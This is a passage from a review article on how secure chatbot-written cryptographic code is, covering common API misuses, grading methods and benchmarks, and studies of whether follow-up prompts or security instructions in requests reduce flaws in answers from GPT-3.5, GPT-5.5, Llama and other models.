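# The reliability of chatbot answers to security-sensitive programming questions, and the effect of follow-up

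## What makes a programming question security-sensitive, and how answers are graded

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models (LLMs), and writing code is one of their most common uses. Programmers ask them how to encrypt a file, store passwords or connect safely to a server, and get an explanation with code they can paste into their programs. Since the early 2020s, researchers have studied how often that code contains security flaws, what the flaws are, and whether a follow-up message gets the chatbot to fix them.

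An answer to a security-sensitive programming question can do exactly what the programmer asked and still leave the data open to an attacker. Siddiq, Devareddy and Santos (2023), whose *SALLM* is a collection of Python tasks for testing code-writing models, define a security-relevant task as one with solutions that are "functionally correct but insecure". Questions about encryption nearly always fit this definition, while questions about sorting a list rarely do, because a bad answer puts the list in the wrong order and the programmer notices.

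### An encryption function that passes its test

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for one Java function that encrypts a message and another that decrypts it. The programmer then runs the obvious test, which is to encrypt a sentence, decrypt the result and compare it with the original. The two match, but they would also match if the code had any of several serious faults.

The first fault concerns the key, the secret value the cipher uses to scramble and unscramble messages. Suppose the chatbot writes the key directly into the code. The test passes because both functions use the same key. But every copy of the program now contains the key, including the copies in the code repository, the backups and the app on each customer's phone, and anyone who obtains one can decrypt the data.

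Another fault lies in how the code applies the cipher. AES, the standard cipher, works on blocks of 128 bits, or sixteen characters of plain English text. A longer message needs a mode of operation, which is a rule for applying the cipher repeatedly. The simplest mode, Electronic Codebook (ECB), encrypts each block on its own. Equal blocks of text then give equal blocks of ciphertext, so someone without the key can see where a message repeats itself, or that today's message is the same as yesterday's. *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2024) points out that a Java programmer can use ECB without naming it, because AES with no mode specified behaves as ECB. *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Mouha and Dworkin, 2023), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls ECB the easiest mode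 to implement and lists products with recorded vulnerabilities because of it, including Zoom. NIST has since decided to limit its approval of ECB to uses that its other standards and guidance specifically allow.

Cipher Block Chaining (CBC) hides the repeats by mixing each block with the encrypted block before it. The first block has nothing before it, so the mode needs a starting value, the initialization vector (IV). The IV need not be secret, but it has to be fresh and unpredictable for every message. Code that uses sixteen zeros each time will pass the test, and will pass it more easily than good code, because a fresh IV has to travel with the encrypted message and a program that drops it on the way cannot decrypt properly. The price of the fixed IV is that two messages with the same opening produce ciphertexts with the same opening. (ECB takes no IV at all, so this fault belongs to the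 CBC version of the function, or to the GCM version below.)

CBC also does not reliably reveal tampering. Mouha and Dworkin describe an old, mistaken assumption that altered ciphertext would decrypt to detectable garbage. Real attacks on the remote-login protocol SSH exploited this weakness. Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) detects tampering by adding a tag, a short check value that the receiver recomputes. If the message was altered, the check fails. GCM's starting value, usually called a nonce (a number used once), must not be reused under the same key. Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *CIPHER*, a benchmark of cryptographic code written by chatbots, that reuse can break secrecy, integrity or both. An answer can therefore name the recommended mode and still be badly insecure.

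The encrypt-and-decrypt test misses these flaws because it uses the functions as an honest user would. They show up only when someone else examines the ciphertext, alters it, or reads the program.

### Passwords, hashes and certificates

People usually supply passwords, which are short and guessable, rather than cryptographic keys, so programs use a key derivation function to turn a password into a key. The function is deliberately slow, so that each guess takes an attacker longer. It also takes a salt, a random value that differs for each user and can be stored openly. A login test passes even if the salt is constant or the function runs too few rounds of computation. With a constant salt, equal passwords give equal keys, so an attacker can work through a dictionary of guesses once and use the results against every user. With too few rounds, an attacker can test each guess quickly.

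A hash function produces a short fixed-length fingerprint of any input, and programs use it to check that a file has not changed. For the old functions MD5 and SHA-1, researchers can construct two different inputs with the same fingerprint, which lets a forged file pass for the genuine one. Storing passwords under a plain hash is a separate mistake, even with a sound function such as SHA-256. SHA-256 is fast, which is useful for large files but also helps a thief with a stolen password database try billions of guesses.

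When a program connects to a server, it should validate the server's certificate by checking that a trusted authority signed the certificate and that the name on it matches the server the program meant to reach. Code that skips these checks still connects and encrypts, but it may be encrypting for an impostor who sits between the two ends and reads everything. Programmers often encounter these checks as an error message during development, and switching them off makes the error go away.

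In all these cases the fault is in how the program calls the cryptographic library, which can itself be flawless. Researchers call this API misuse, after the application programming interface (API), the set of functions that a library offers. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, a study of Java code from GPT-5.5 and an open model, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) write that a correct call can depend on the algorithm, its parameters, the order of the calls, the handling of secrets and the verification of identity. The compiler checks hardly any of these requirements.

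Researchers label flaws with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software weakness, so that they can count and compare them. Firouzi and Ghafari classify ECB as CWE-327, a constant key as CWE-798, and a fixed IV or salt as CWE-330. The list also covers weaknesses outside cryptography, such as SQL injection (CWE-89), in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. Some entries are subcategories of others. Siddiq and colleagues observe that a benchmark that mixes broad and narrow entries will appear to cover more kinds of weakness than it does.

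### Four ways to grade an answer

*How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) sorts the methods of judging code into manual review, LLM judges, and tools such as static analysis. A fourth method is to run the code against security tests. The choice of method strongly affects the percentages that studies report.

In manual review, people check the code against a list of rules. Firouzi and Ghafari used thirteen rules for encryption. Two reviewers read each of ChatGPT's answers separately and discussed their differences, and a third settled any that remained. Their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82), which shows that they applied the rules consistently but not that the rules were good. The list counts every use of CBC as a violation because the reviewers could not know where the code would run, although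 the study itself treats CBC as acceptable outside client-server settings. It also accepts a key derivation function with 1,000 rounds, while current guidance for common functions recommends hundreds of thousands. A stricter or laxer list would give a different flaw rate for the same answers. Manual review also takes a lot of labour. In Lu and colleagues' study, one author reviewed every valid program out of 23,760 attempts, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have agreed.

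Under any grading method, a program that passes may still have flaws the graders did not check for. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers label 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, checking each only for the one weakness its task was meant to provoke. A program labeled "secure" may therefore contain others. Lu and colleagues give the same warning about their phrase "no detected misuse", which means only that the graders found none of the listed patterns.

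Static analysis checks the text of a program against rules without running it. Tools such as CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit look for known bad calls, and some trace whether text from outside can reach a sensitive operation. They take little effort to run, give the same result each time, and cover parts of the program that no test runs. But they did poorly against the 1,080 human labels. CodeQL found 34% of the flawed programs and Semgrep 54%. Semgrep agreed with the reviewers on only 65% of individual programs, when two graders labeling programs "secure" at random at the same rates as Semgrep and the reviewers would agree on about 52%. Semgrep judged 60% of programs secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, largely because its false alarms made up for the flaws it missed.

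Static analysis tools' misses matter particularly for cryptography. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) took 654 Python programs that Bandit and Semgrep had both passed, had an LLM pick out suspect ones, and tried to exploit those in a sealed environment. They fully or partly succeeded with 95 programs, about one in seven of the 654. Frequent weaknesses included weak random-number generators and password hashes that are too quick to compute, neither of which the tools had flagged. Many of the programs came from collections of deliberately risky code, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary chatbot answers, but the result does show that a clean scan is weak evidence of security. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) adds that a superficial rewrite can silence a warning and leave the exploitable behaviour in place, so a study that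 grades revised code with the same kind of tool could count vulnerable code as fixed.

Security tests run the program on hostile input and check what happens. Each SALLM task has a functional test and a security test. In one task, the program fetches a GitHub user's public profile. The functional test supplies one username that exists and one that does not. The security test supplies a "username" that is really a path to another part of the site and checks that the program does not return what is there. Failing such a test is strong evidence of a flaw, but the tests catch only flaws that the test writer anticipated and that running the program can reveal. Encrypting the same sentence twice and comparing the results would expose both ECB and a fixed IV, but a key written into the source code does not show in the output. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and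 Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, could use only about 60% of the tasks in one existing collection, because the rest had rule-based checks and no runnable security test.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. For CIPHER, Manolov and colleagues gave GPT-4o each program with numbered lines and a list of 58 types of flaw, and required it to cite the offending lines. They told it to ignore comments and reassuring variable names, and took a majority vote over several passes. In a hand audit of 210 verdicts, the judge had caught 85% of the flaws the experts found, and the experts confirmed 87% of the flaws it reported. This is far better than the results of the static tools above, though those were tested on different code and the judge had a list of flaws made for the purpose. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure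 Code Generation* (2026) reports a direct comparison, in which a small model trained as a judge beat static tools by a wide margin on 142 programs labelled by people. However, an LLM's verdict can change with the wording of the prompt, and the model grades the code without running it. Manolov and colleagues also concede that a GPT judge may miss the same flaws as the GPT models it grades.

### Why the best of several tries is the wrong score

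Coding benchmarks usually draw several answers to each problem and count the problem as solved if any of them works. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave this score, pass@k, its standard form. Draw n answers, of which c are correct. The chance that a random pick of k answers contains at least one correct one is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

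where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and the score is the average over all problems. Extra tries raise it a good deal. OpenAI's early model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one try each, and 70.2% with a hundred.

Chen and colleagues note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle who already knows the tests pick the best answer. This is a fair model of a programmer writing ordinary code, who can run five answers and keep the one that works, but a poor one for security-sensitive questions, because insecure answers may run too. The stronger part of Manolov and colleagues' objection is that developers cannot reliably tell the clean answer from the flawed ones without expert review. Their claim that "one vulnerability is enough" overstates the case if read literally, because the programmer pastes in only one answer and flaws in the other four do no harm.

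If a chatbot gives ten answers to one question and seven are flawed, then by the formula a random pick of five has a 92% chance (1 − 21/252) of containing at least one clean answer. A user who asks once has a 30% chance of getting a clean answer.

Security scores with the same name can be calculated differently. SALLM's secure@k requires all k answers to be clean, while its vulnerable@k counts a task if at least one answer is flawed. In *RealSec-bench* (2026), Secure@k requires only one clean answer out of k. The difference disappears when k is 1, as when someone asks a chatbot a question and takes the reply. CIPHER's vulnerability rate, the share of all answers with at least one detected flaw, measures this single-answer case directly.

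Code that does nothing useful can still score well on vulnerability rate. Among the five models that Siddiq and colleagues tested, StarCoder did best on vulnerable@k and worst at producing code that worked. Rawal and colleagues therefore report the correct and secure rate, the share of answers that pass both the functional and the security tests. Lu and colleagues distinguish the misuse rate among valid programs from the share of all attempts that produce a valid program with no detected misuse. If 100 attempts give 80 valid programs and 20 of those contain a misuse, the first figure is 25% and the second is 60%.

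### Single requests and follow-up messages

Most of this grading applies to single-turn use, where the user sends one complete request and gets one reply. In multi-turn use, the user spreads the request over several messages. Rawal and colleagues built three-message versions of single-turn tasks, in which the user adds features step by step (expansion), revises an earlier instruction (editing), or asks for a tidier structure with the same behaviour (refactoring). By the last message, the goal is always the same as in the single-turn task, so the original tests still apply.

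Other follow-ups are about the answer and don't change the task. A general follow-up requests more security, or a check, without naming a flaw, as in "Examine your code line by line and make sure each line is secure." A pointed follow-up names the suspect line or the suspected flaw, for example by asking whether the constant salt on line 6 is a risk. Firouzi and Ghafari tried both kinds on ChatGPT in their 2024 study. A request for secure code in the opening message is not a follow-up, and CIPHER varies only that opening. Pointed follow-ups are harder for the user, who has to suspect the right line before the chatbot has said anything about it.

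## One hundred encryption questions put to ChatGPT

In a 2024 study, Firouzi and Ghafari examined how insecure a chatbot's first answer about encryption is and how much a follow-up fixes. They tested only ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, and only on symmetric encryption in Java, in which the same secret key encrypts and decrypts the data. The questions came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions and the asker can mark one reply as the accepted answer.

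### The Stack Overflow baseline

Firouzi and Ghafari first reviewed 400 human-written posts by hand, checked the code against their thirteen rules, and found 559 violations in 327 of the posts. Of the 251 posts with an accepted answer, 32 had no violations. In seventeen posts, the user asked directly about security, and only two of those posts got an accepted answer without a violation. In two others, the accepted answer added a flaw that was not in the question.

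They then turned the rules into search patterns, ran them over 3,426 posts, and checked by hand what the patterns could not settle, such as whether a fixed string in the code was actually passed to the cipher. They found 5,305 violations in 3,174 posts.

| What counted as a violation | Posts |
| --- | --- |
| CBC mode | 1,551 |
| ECB mode, named or by default | 1,477 |
| Key written into the code | 738 |
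| Outdated cipher, such as DES | 629 |
| Constant IV | 314 |
| Weak method of turning a password into a key | 270 |
| Password written into the code | 182 |
| Constant salt | 111 |
| Fewer than 1,000 rounds of key derivation | 21 |
| Salt too short | 4 |
| Poor random source for the key | 4 |
| Password for Java's key file written into the code | 4 |

(The thirteenth rule, against a badly derived IV, caught one post among the 400 and has no count in the larger search.)

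Most programmers picked a sound cipher but chose the wrong mode. Of the 2,797 posts that used AES, 87% used ECB or CBC. Posts that used GCM were far less likely to contain violations (30 of 198 did), partly because code in GCM mode cannot break either of the two rules about modes.

Some of the violations are arguably not mistakes. People who post example code often write something like `salt="1234"` so that the example runs, and expect the reader to replace it. Firouzi and Ghafari reply that the posts almost never include a warning, and that a novice who does replace the value will probably use another constant. On their strictest count, 82% of the 400 posts had a violation. Excluding the demonstration constants left 312 posts (78%), and also dropping the rule against CBC left 180 (45%), their most lenient count. The CBC rule accounts for most of the difference, and it also matters for the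 chatbot's answers.

Stack Overflow gives users reputation points and badges for well-received answers on a topic, but expertise measured this way did not seem to help. Fifteen answerers with a security badge contributed to 84 flawed posts, 27 with a cryptography badge to 158, and 192 with a reputation of at least 2,000 to 336. The flawed posts in all three groups averaged a little over one violation each. These counts leave out the clean answers the same people wrote, so they can't show how often badge holders make mistakes, which weakens the finding that badges are a poor guide.

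The figure of 327 out of 400, or 82%, describes how often a reader who copies code from the page is likely to meet a violation, rather than how often answerers introduced one. Most of the violations in the larger search were already in the asker's code, and the accepted answers introduced 266 new ones, in 234 posts. The 82% therefore includes cases where answerers failed to mention flaws they hadn't been asked about, and the chatbot failed in much the same way.

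### From the bare question to the suspect line

Firouzi and Ghafari took 100 posts that had an accepted answer and at least one violation, and gave ChatGPT each question exactly as the programmer had written it. They judged 67 replies about as good as the accepted answer, meaning a reader could easily reach a solution from the reply. The other 33 were correct but too general to be of much use.

Three replies were free of violations. ChatGPT corrected five violations, in three posts, and introduced four new ones elsewhere.

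In most cases, the chatbot's answer kept the flaws in the code it was given. This is understandable, because the programmer had usually asked about something else, often an error message. Those messages are misleading. Of 61 complaints about bad padding in the 400 posts, only 19 involved padding, and many of the rest came from how the program converted bytes to text. A reply that fixes such an error and leaves the rest of the program alone has answered the question.

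Next, they explicitly asked for a "secure" solution to each question, and this time 42 of the 100 answers were clean. This was the largest gain in the study, and the user needed no expertise to get it. GPT-3.5 could evidently write many of these answers properly but did not do so by default.

For each remaining violation, Firouzi and Ghafari then asked ChatGPT to evaluate the security of the exact line that contained it. This resolved the violations in 26 more posts, bringing the total to 68. The other 32 stayed flawed mostly because ChatGPT maintained that CBC was secure and gave no warning, even when the code was meant for communication between a client and a server, where someone on the network can alter messages.

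Users need some knowledge to name the insecure line, so the researchers also tried more general requests. They asked ChatGPT for an example in which every line is secure, asked it to examine its code line by line, and asked it to make sure that each line is secure for production. None of these helped. Asking for a "secure example for production" only added warnings about hard-coded values. The researchers give no counts for these general requests, so there may have been a small improvement, but hardly one on the scale of the 26 posts.

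The individual replies show a pattern that the totals hide. ChatGPT often recognised an outdated choice and recommended a replacement only one step better:

- It flagged DES as insecure and suggested 3DES, itself an outdated cipher built from DES, while noting that AES with a 256-bit key would be stronger still.
- It flagged ECB and in some cases suggested CBC.
- It flagged SHA-1 for making keys out of passwords and sometimes suggested a plain SHA-256 hash, which is also too fast for the job.

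ChatGPT handled constants similarly. When asked about a line with a hard-coded secret, it mostly told the user to substitute their own, which leaves a novice with a different hard-coded secret. In one reply, it put a password in the code and, beside it, advised the reader to choose a strong passphrase and store it securely.

ChatGPT was also inconsistent from one post to the next. In one answer it told the user to raise the number of key-derivation rounds to at least 1,000, but in another it missed the same violation.

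The clearest inconsistency came from post 18291987, which concerns a client-server chat application. ChatGPT first recommended GCM, which was right, but when Firouzi and Ghafari later asked the same question in the same wording, it recommended CBC. Whether a user got good advice therefore depended on luck. In the group's next study, *ChatGPT's Potential in Cryptography Misuse Detection*, Firouzi, Ghafari and Ebrahimi (2024) had GPT-3.5 assess existing code. They again encountered advice to use CBC on the same post, and this time they ran every query three times because the answers vary.

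### Post 3451670

In one example of careful prompting, Firouzi and Ghafari took post 3451670 and added detailed instructions to the question. They asked for a secure algorithm, mode, and IV, and for protection of confidentiality and integrity. They also wrote "Do not use hard-coded secrets" and told ChatGPT to make sure every line followed the instructions. Few programmers would write such a prompt, and anyone who could would already know most of what the answer should contain.

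The reply got the visible part right. It dropped the constant key, chose AES in GCM mode, and generated a fresh random IV of 12 bytes. The trouble was in where the key came from. The program set a username, the password `Password1` and the salt `deliciously salty` as fixed text, joined them into one string, ran SHA-256 over the string once, and used the first 16 bytes as the key. (The salt's variable is called `SALT2` in a program that has only one salt, which suggests that ChatGPT copied it from the code in the question.)

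That leaves four faults. The salt is the same for everyone, and the password is in the source code, in spite of the instruction. A single pass of SHA-256 gives an attacker very cheap guesses. The last fault is in this line:

`String combined = salt + username + password;`

Joining the username and password directly loses the boundary between them. A user called `user1` with the password `password` and a user called `user` with the password `1password` both produce the text `user1password` after the salt, so the program gives them the same key, and either could decrypt the other's data. This is a known problem, and NIST's *SHA-3 Derived Functions* defines a hash function called TupleHash partly to avoid it. TupleHash records the length of each piece as well as its content, so these two users' inputs would give different results.

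Firouzi and Ghafari write that the fault could have "catastrophic consequences". That seems strong for this program, because an outsider would already need to know a victim's password to match the victim's key on purpose. Still, the username was in the formula to give each user a different key, and it does not reliably do so. The fault is also the hardest of the four to notice. Neither it nor the single pass of SHA-256 breaks any of the thirteen rules, so a grader going strictly by the list would mark the answer down only for the salt and the password.

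When a follow-up asked about the risk on the line with the salt, ChatGPT correctly explained why a constant salt is unsafe and supplied replacement code that generates 16 random bytes and converts them to text for storage. The advice is sound, but the new code makes a different salt each time it runs. Unless the programmer also saves the old salt, the next run will derive a different key and fail to decrypt existing data. Giving each user a random salt of fixed length would also separate `user1` from `user`, since their joined strings would no longer begin the same way.

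They next asked a broad question, "Are there any other security risks in your provided code?" ChatGPT missed the hard-coded password but recommended replacing the plain hash with a key derivation function. The plain hash is a real fault, arguably more serious than some that the rules count, but a tally by the rules would include only the miss.

Finally they asked about the line with the password, and ChatGPT gave a secure suggestion. It did not mention the joined fields in any of these exchanges. Firouzi and Ghafari do not report asking about the line that joins them, so it is unknown whether a specific question would have worked there. In this example, a user who relied on general requests, even very detailed ones, would have kept the password in the code, and a user who worked through the thirteen rules line by line could still have missed the shared key.

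### How far the numbers carry

Three of the hundred answers were clean. Every post already contained a violation, so the chatbot usually started from flawed code, and the figure measures how often GPT-3.5 cleaned up a program without being asked to. It is not a base rate, and it is little guide to the answer a programmer would get by typing "write me a function that encrypts a file" without supplying any code.

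Picking only flawed posts cannot account for most of ChatGPT's bad result on questions like these. Of the 251 posts with an accepted answer, 219 had a violation. If the hundred are typical of those 219, and ChatGPT would have answered all of the other 32 without a violation, it would still have answered only about 15% of the 251 without one. The bigger uncertainty is whether other encryption questions resemble these.

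The same selection prevents a fair comparison between ChatGPT and human answerers. The study included only posts that contained a violation, so the human answers score zero by construction, and a result of three to zero is no evidence that ChatGPT beats an accepted answer. The study's title, which advises separating from Stack Overflow, goes further than this comparison allows. Firouzi and Ghafari conclude more modestly that ChatGPT helps developers who engage with it properly but cannot replace human expertise.

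The rules also raise some figures and lower others. The blanket rule against CBC accounts for most of the 32 posts that still failed at the final step. The rule was right for the chat application but too strict for a program that encrypts a file on the user's own disk, where ChatGPT's defence of CBC was reasonable. Nobody recounted the chatbot's answers without the CBC rule, as Firouzi and Ghafari did for the human posts, but doing so would presumably raise the final figure well above 68.

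The list's rules on passwords are odd. It counts PBKDF2, a standard key derivation function, as a violation when it runs on SHA-1. However, *Recommendation for Password-Based Key Derivation* (Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2010), NIST's guidance on the subject, approves PBKDF2 with any approved hash function, which at the time included SHA-1. The known weakness of SHA-1 does not affect this use. A bare SHA-256 hash passes as "secure but not the best practice", although it does nothing to slow an attacker's guesses. An answer that uses PBKDF2 on SHA-1 with many rounds therefore scores worse than one that uses bare SHA-256, although it is plainly better. The list is also too lenient on salts, accepting 64 bits where NIST's guidance requires at least 128 random bits. Its minimum of 1,000 rounds matches the guidance, but that figure dates from 2010, and NIST has since announced that it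 plans to revise the document.

These quirks matter less when comparing steps, because every step was graded against the same list. The rise from 3 to 42 is far too large to be explained by chance or a few debatable rules. With a hundred questions, the margin of error on the 42 is about ten points either way.

The count rose from 42 to 68 when Firouzi and Ghafari asked about specific lines, which they could identify because they had already graded the answers against the list. A programmer ordinarily has neither the list nor the grades. The 26 extra posts therefore reflect the questioner's knowledge as well as the chatbot's, and are close to the best case for a user who suspects exactly the right lines. For a user who suspects nothing, the relevant figure is still 42, or 3 if they don't mention security at all.

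The follow-up questions also covered only flawed lines. A chatbot that backs down whenever a user sounds doubtful would do well on such a test, but it would "fix" sound lines just as readily. Asking about some sound lines as well would have shown whether GPT-3.5 was recognizing errors or just backing down. It kept defending CBC under the same kind of questioning in most of the 32 posts that stayed flawed, which hints that it was doing more than giving way. This is only a hint, though, and the chatbot was often wrong about CBC.

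Some of the 26 might also have come right if the researchers had simply asked the same question again. They asked the pointed questions only after an answer had failed, and post 18291987 shows that the same question can get a good answer one day and a bad one the next. The general requests serve as a rough control, because they also gave ChatGPT another chance and did not help. But without counts for those requests, the effect of naming the line cannot be separated from the effect of a second try. Later experiments on chatbots that revise their own code handle this problem better, using more models and stricter comparisons.

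Finally, GPT-3.5 is an old model. Lu and colleagues detected a misuse in 36.6% of the valid Java programs that GPT-5.5 wrote from the task alone, and in 58.5% of those from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Both rates are well below GPT-3.5's 97 in 100 here, but the newer models were writing fresh code for set tasks and had no flawed Stack Overflow program to copy.

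## How often newer models' answers are flawed, and what asking for secure code changes

In two 2026 studies, researchers asked newer models to write new cryptographic code and varied what the request said about security. Lu and colleagues, at the University of Auckland, found that a short general instruction roughly halved the rate of misuse in GPT-5.5's programs. Manolov and colleagues, who built the CIPHER benchmark, gave seven models much more specific instructions, and the average flaw rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. The two teams also report very different baseline flaw rates. Much of the disagreement comes from how they chose and graded their tasks.

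### Twelve Java tasks

Lu and colleagues took their tasks from an earlier study by Mousavi and colleagues, in which about 70% of ChatGPT's programs contained a misuse. Nine of the twelve tasks use Java's cryptography library, for example to encrypt with a shared key, sign a message, or turn a password into a key. The other three concern secure connections: opening one, checking that the server has the intended name, and validating its certificate. Each task came in three wordings, and GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.3 70B each answered every wording 30 times under each of eleven conditions, which differed in what the model received along with the task. That gave 1,080 programs per model in each condition and 23,760 in total.

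A program counted as valid if it compiled and used the part of the library that the task called for. The reviewer checked only valid programs for security, looking for thirteen kinds of misuse. The reviewer judged each program by hand, compared the result with that of CryptoGuard, a scanner for cryptographic mistakes, and rechecked any program where the two results differed.

When GPT-5.5 received only the task, its 1,080 attempts gave 1,019 valid programs, and 373 of those contained at least one misuse. The study's three measures follow from these counts:

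- Validity is 1,019 / 1,080, or 94.4%.
- The misuse rate among valid programs is 373 / 1,019, or 36.6%.
- The joint yield, the share of all attempts that are both valid and free of detected misuse, is (1,019 − 373) / 1,080, or 59.8%.

For Llama the three figures were 90.1%, 58.5% and 37.4%.

The results behind these averages varied widely by task. GPT-5.5 produced no detected misuse in public-key encryption, digital signatures or random-number generation, but did badly on key derivation, key storage and opening a secure connection. Llama's results varied even more. Every valid program it wrote contained a misuse in six of the twelve tasks, including ordinary symmetric encryption, key derivation and all three connection tasks, and those six accounted for at least 433 of its 569 flawed programs. It had no detected misuse in public-key encryption or signatures. A different selection of tasks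 would therefore have given a quite different average.

GPT-5.5's invalid programs were even more concentrated. Judging by the validity rates for each task, 60 of the 61 came from checking the server's name and validating its certificate. Some of those may have been sound, because programs that did the check through a different part of the library also counted as invalid.

Lu and colleagues attribute the spread to details the requests leave out. A request for a key derived from a password usually doesn't mention the salt, the number of rounds or where the password comes from, so the model has to choose them. The study's own instructions may have increased the number of misuses. Every request asked for one self-contained program with a main function to test it, and the easy way to supply a password in such a program is to hard-code it, which breaks the rule against constant passwords. Some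 of the misuses may be demonstration constants like the ones on Stack Overflow.

GPT-5.5 also ran with its reasoning switched off, so it wrote each program without first working through the problem, which may well have affected the results. According to MSP Channel's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, OpenAI's reasoning GPT-5 models passed 70% or more of a set of security tests, while GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason first, passed 52%. OpenAI may have trained these models differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, 36.6% could easily be too high an estimate for someone who uses GPT-5.5 with reasoning on.

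### A short instruction to write secure code

The smallest change to the request was three sentences that gave the model the role of a senior software engineer, told it to "always produce secure, modern code", and ended with "Avoid insecure or outdated algorithms and modes."

GPT-5.5's misuse rate fell by 18.9 percentage points, to about 17.7%. Llama's fell by 5.2 points, to about 53.3%, and Lu and colleagues describe that effect as less stable. The instruction contains almost no technical information, so GPT-5.5 was already able to write the safer answers. This fits the 2024 result with GPT-3.5, where asking for a "secure" solution raised the number of clean answers from 3 to 42 in 100.

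Another experiment points to the same unused ability. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) left the weights of five models unchanged and added one fixed adjustment to each model's internal activity while it wrote code. This raised the rate of secure choices in calls to cryptographic libraries by 5 to 15 points. Chatbot users can't make this adjustment, and the experiment didn't vary the wording of the request.

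Even with the instruction to write secure code, more than one in six of GPT-5.5's valid programs contained a misuse. Lu and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt, which developers use for standing instructions and which is separate from the request, so the same words typed into a chat window might work somewhat better or worse.

### Supplying reference material

In the remaining nine conditions, the model received reference material with the task, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Lu and colleagues collected 2,954 passages, nearly all from official Java documentation and guides. The collection also included 20 complete code examples, 13 short notes on known misuses, and seven passages from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security advice. For each task, a search program picked five passages and inserted them into the request. One search program matched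 keywords, and three others compared passages with the task by meaning, each using a different model to represent meaning as numbers. In another condition, the first author picked the passages by hand. The last four conditions restricted the search to one type of material.

The table shows the share of valid programs with a detected misuse. Some figures come from subtracting the reported change from the first row, so they may be off by a tenth of a point.

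| What the model received with the task | GPT-5.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| Security instruction | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Keyword search | 13.2% | 50.6% |
| Search by meaning (Jina) | 5.6% | 25.8% |
| Search by meaning (Qwen) | 14.2% | 27.8% |
| Search by meaning (OpenAI) | 7.4% | 29.5% |
| Passages picked by hand | 9.1% | 21.5% |
| API documentation only | 23.1% | 45.7% |
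| Official guides only | 14.0% | 39.4% |
| Code examples only | 10.5% | 21.4% |
| Misuse notes only | 0.0% | 29.5% |

The keyword search found at least one of the hand-picked passages for only half of the task descriptions, against 89% for the Qwen search, yet GPT-5.5 did about equally well with both. Llama benefited little from the keyword search and did best with complete examples or hand-picked passages. Perhaps GPT-5.5 mostly needed a reminder that security mattered, while Llama needed something to copy. This is a guess, because there were only twelve tasks and the uncertainty ranges are wide. When Lu and colleagues compared each single type of material with a search of the whole collection, only one of the eight differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

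With the misuse notes, GPT-5.5 had no detected misuse in 1,016 valid programs. Its validity was 94.1%, compared with 100% when the same search covered the whole collection and 94.4% with no material at all. The notes hardly lowered validity relative to no material, but they didn't give the help with writing a working program that other passages gave. Counting every attempt, 94.1% were both valid and free of detected misuse, the highest share GPT-5.5 reached under any condition.

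The zero still needs a heavy discount, because the thirteen notes given to GPT-5.5 came from Mousavi and colleagues' list of misuses, and the reviewer graded the programs against the same list. Each note described one mistake, explained the consequence and gave a rule for avoiding it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the result can't show how the model would do on flaws outside the list. The list has obvious gaps. For example, it has no entry for encryption that fails to detect tampering. Pasting in a list of mistakes looks like an easy and effective way for a team to prevent those mistakes, but it protects much less well against others.

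### One task in three wordings

CIPHER tests more directly how the wording of a request affects the security of the code. Manolov and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 150 Python tasks, all asking for the same function. The insecure version includes plausible bad advice, such as "for compatibility, disable certificate validation". The neutral version asks for production-ready code without mentioning security specifically. The secure version spells out requirements, such as a fresh nonce for every message, and forbids known mistakes. Each model answered all 450 requests five times, for a total of 2,250 answers per model. The table gives the share of answers with at least one detected flaw.

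| Model | Insecure wording | Neutral wording | Secure wording | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 68.8% | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 65.3% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 90.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.5% | 80.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 84.5% | 71.3% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 62.9% | 53.7% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
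| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 81.7% | 76.1% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| All models | 76.9% | 74.2% | 71.7% | |

Asking for secure code instead of using neutral wording helped Gemini most, by 7.2 points, and made no difference for GPT-5.1 Codex. The overall drop of 2.5 points is hard to tell from zero, because Manolov and colleagues calculated their error margins as if five answers to the same request were independent, which makes the margins too narrow.

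Three of the four commercial models unexpectedly gave answers with fewer flaws when the request included insecure advice. Perhaps an instruction to switch off certificate checks draws a newer model's attention to security, or leads it to refuse and write less code, but Manolov and colleagues don't explain the result.

They attribute the small effect of the secure wording to models fixing the mistake the request names and leaving the others. An answer may drop the fixed IV and still lack any protection against tampering. Such a fix barely lowers the vulnerability rate, because most of the answers still have another flaw. Suppose there are five kinds of flaw, each with an independent 24% chance of appearing in an answer. About 75% of answers would then be flawed. If the request eliminated one of the five, the rate would fall only to about 67%.

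### The judge and the small model

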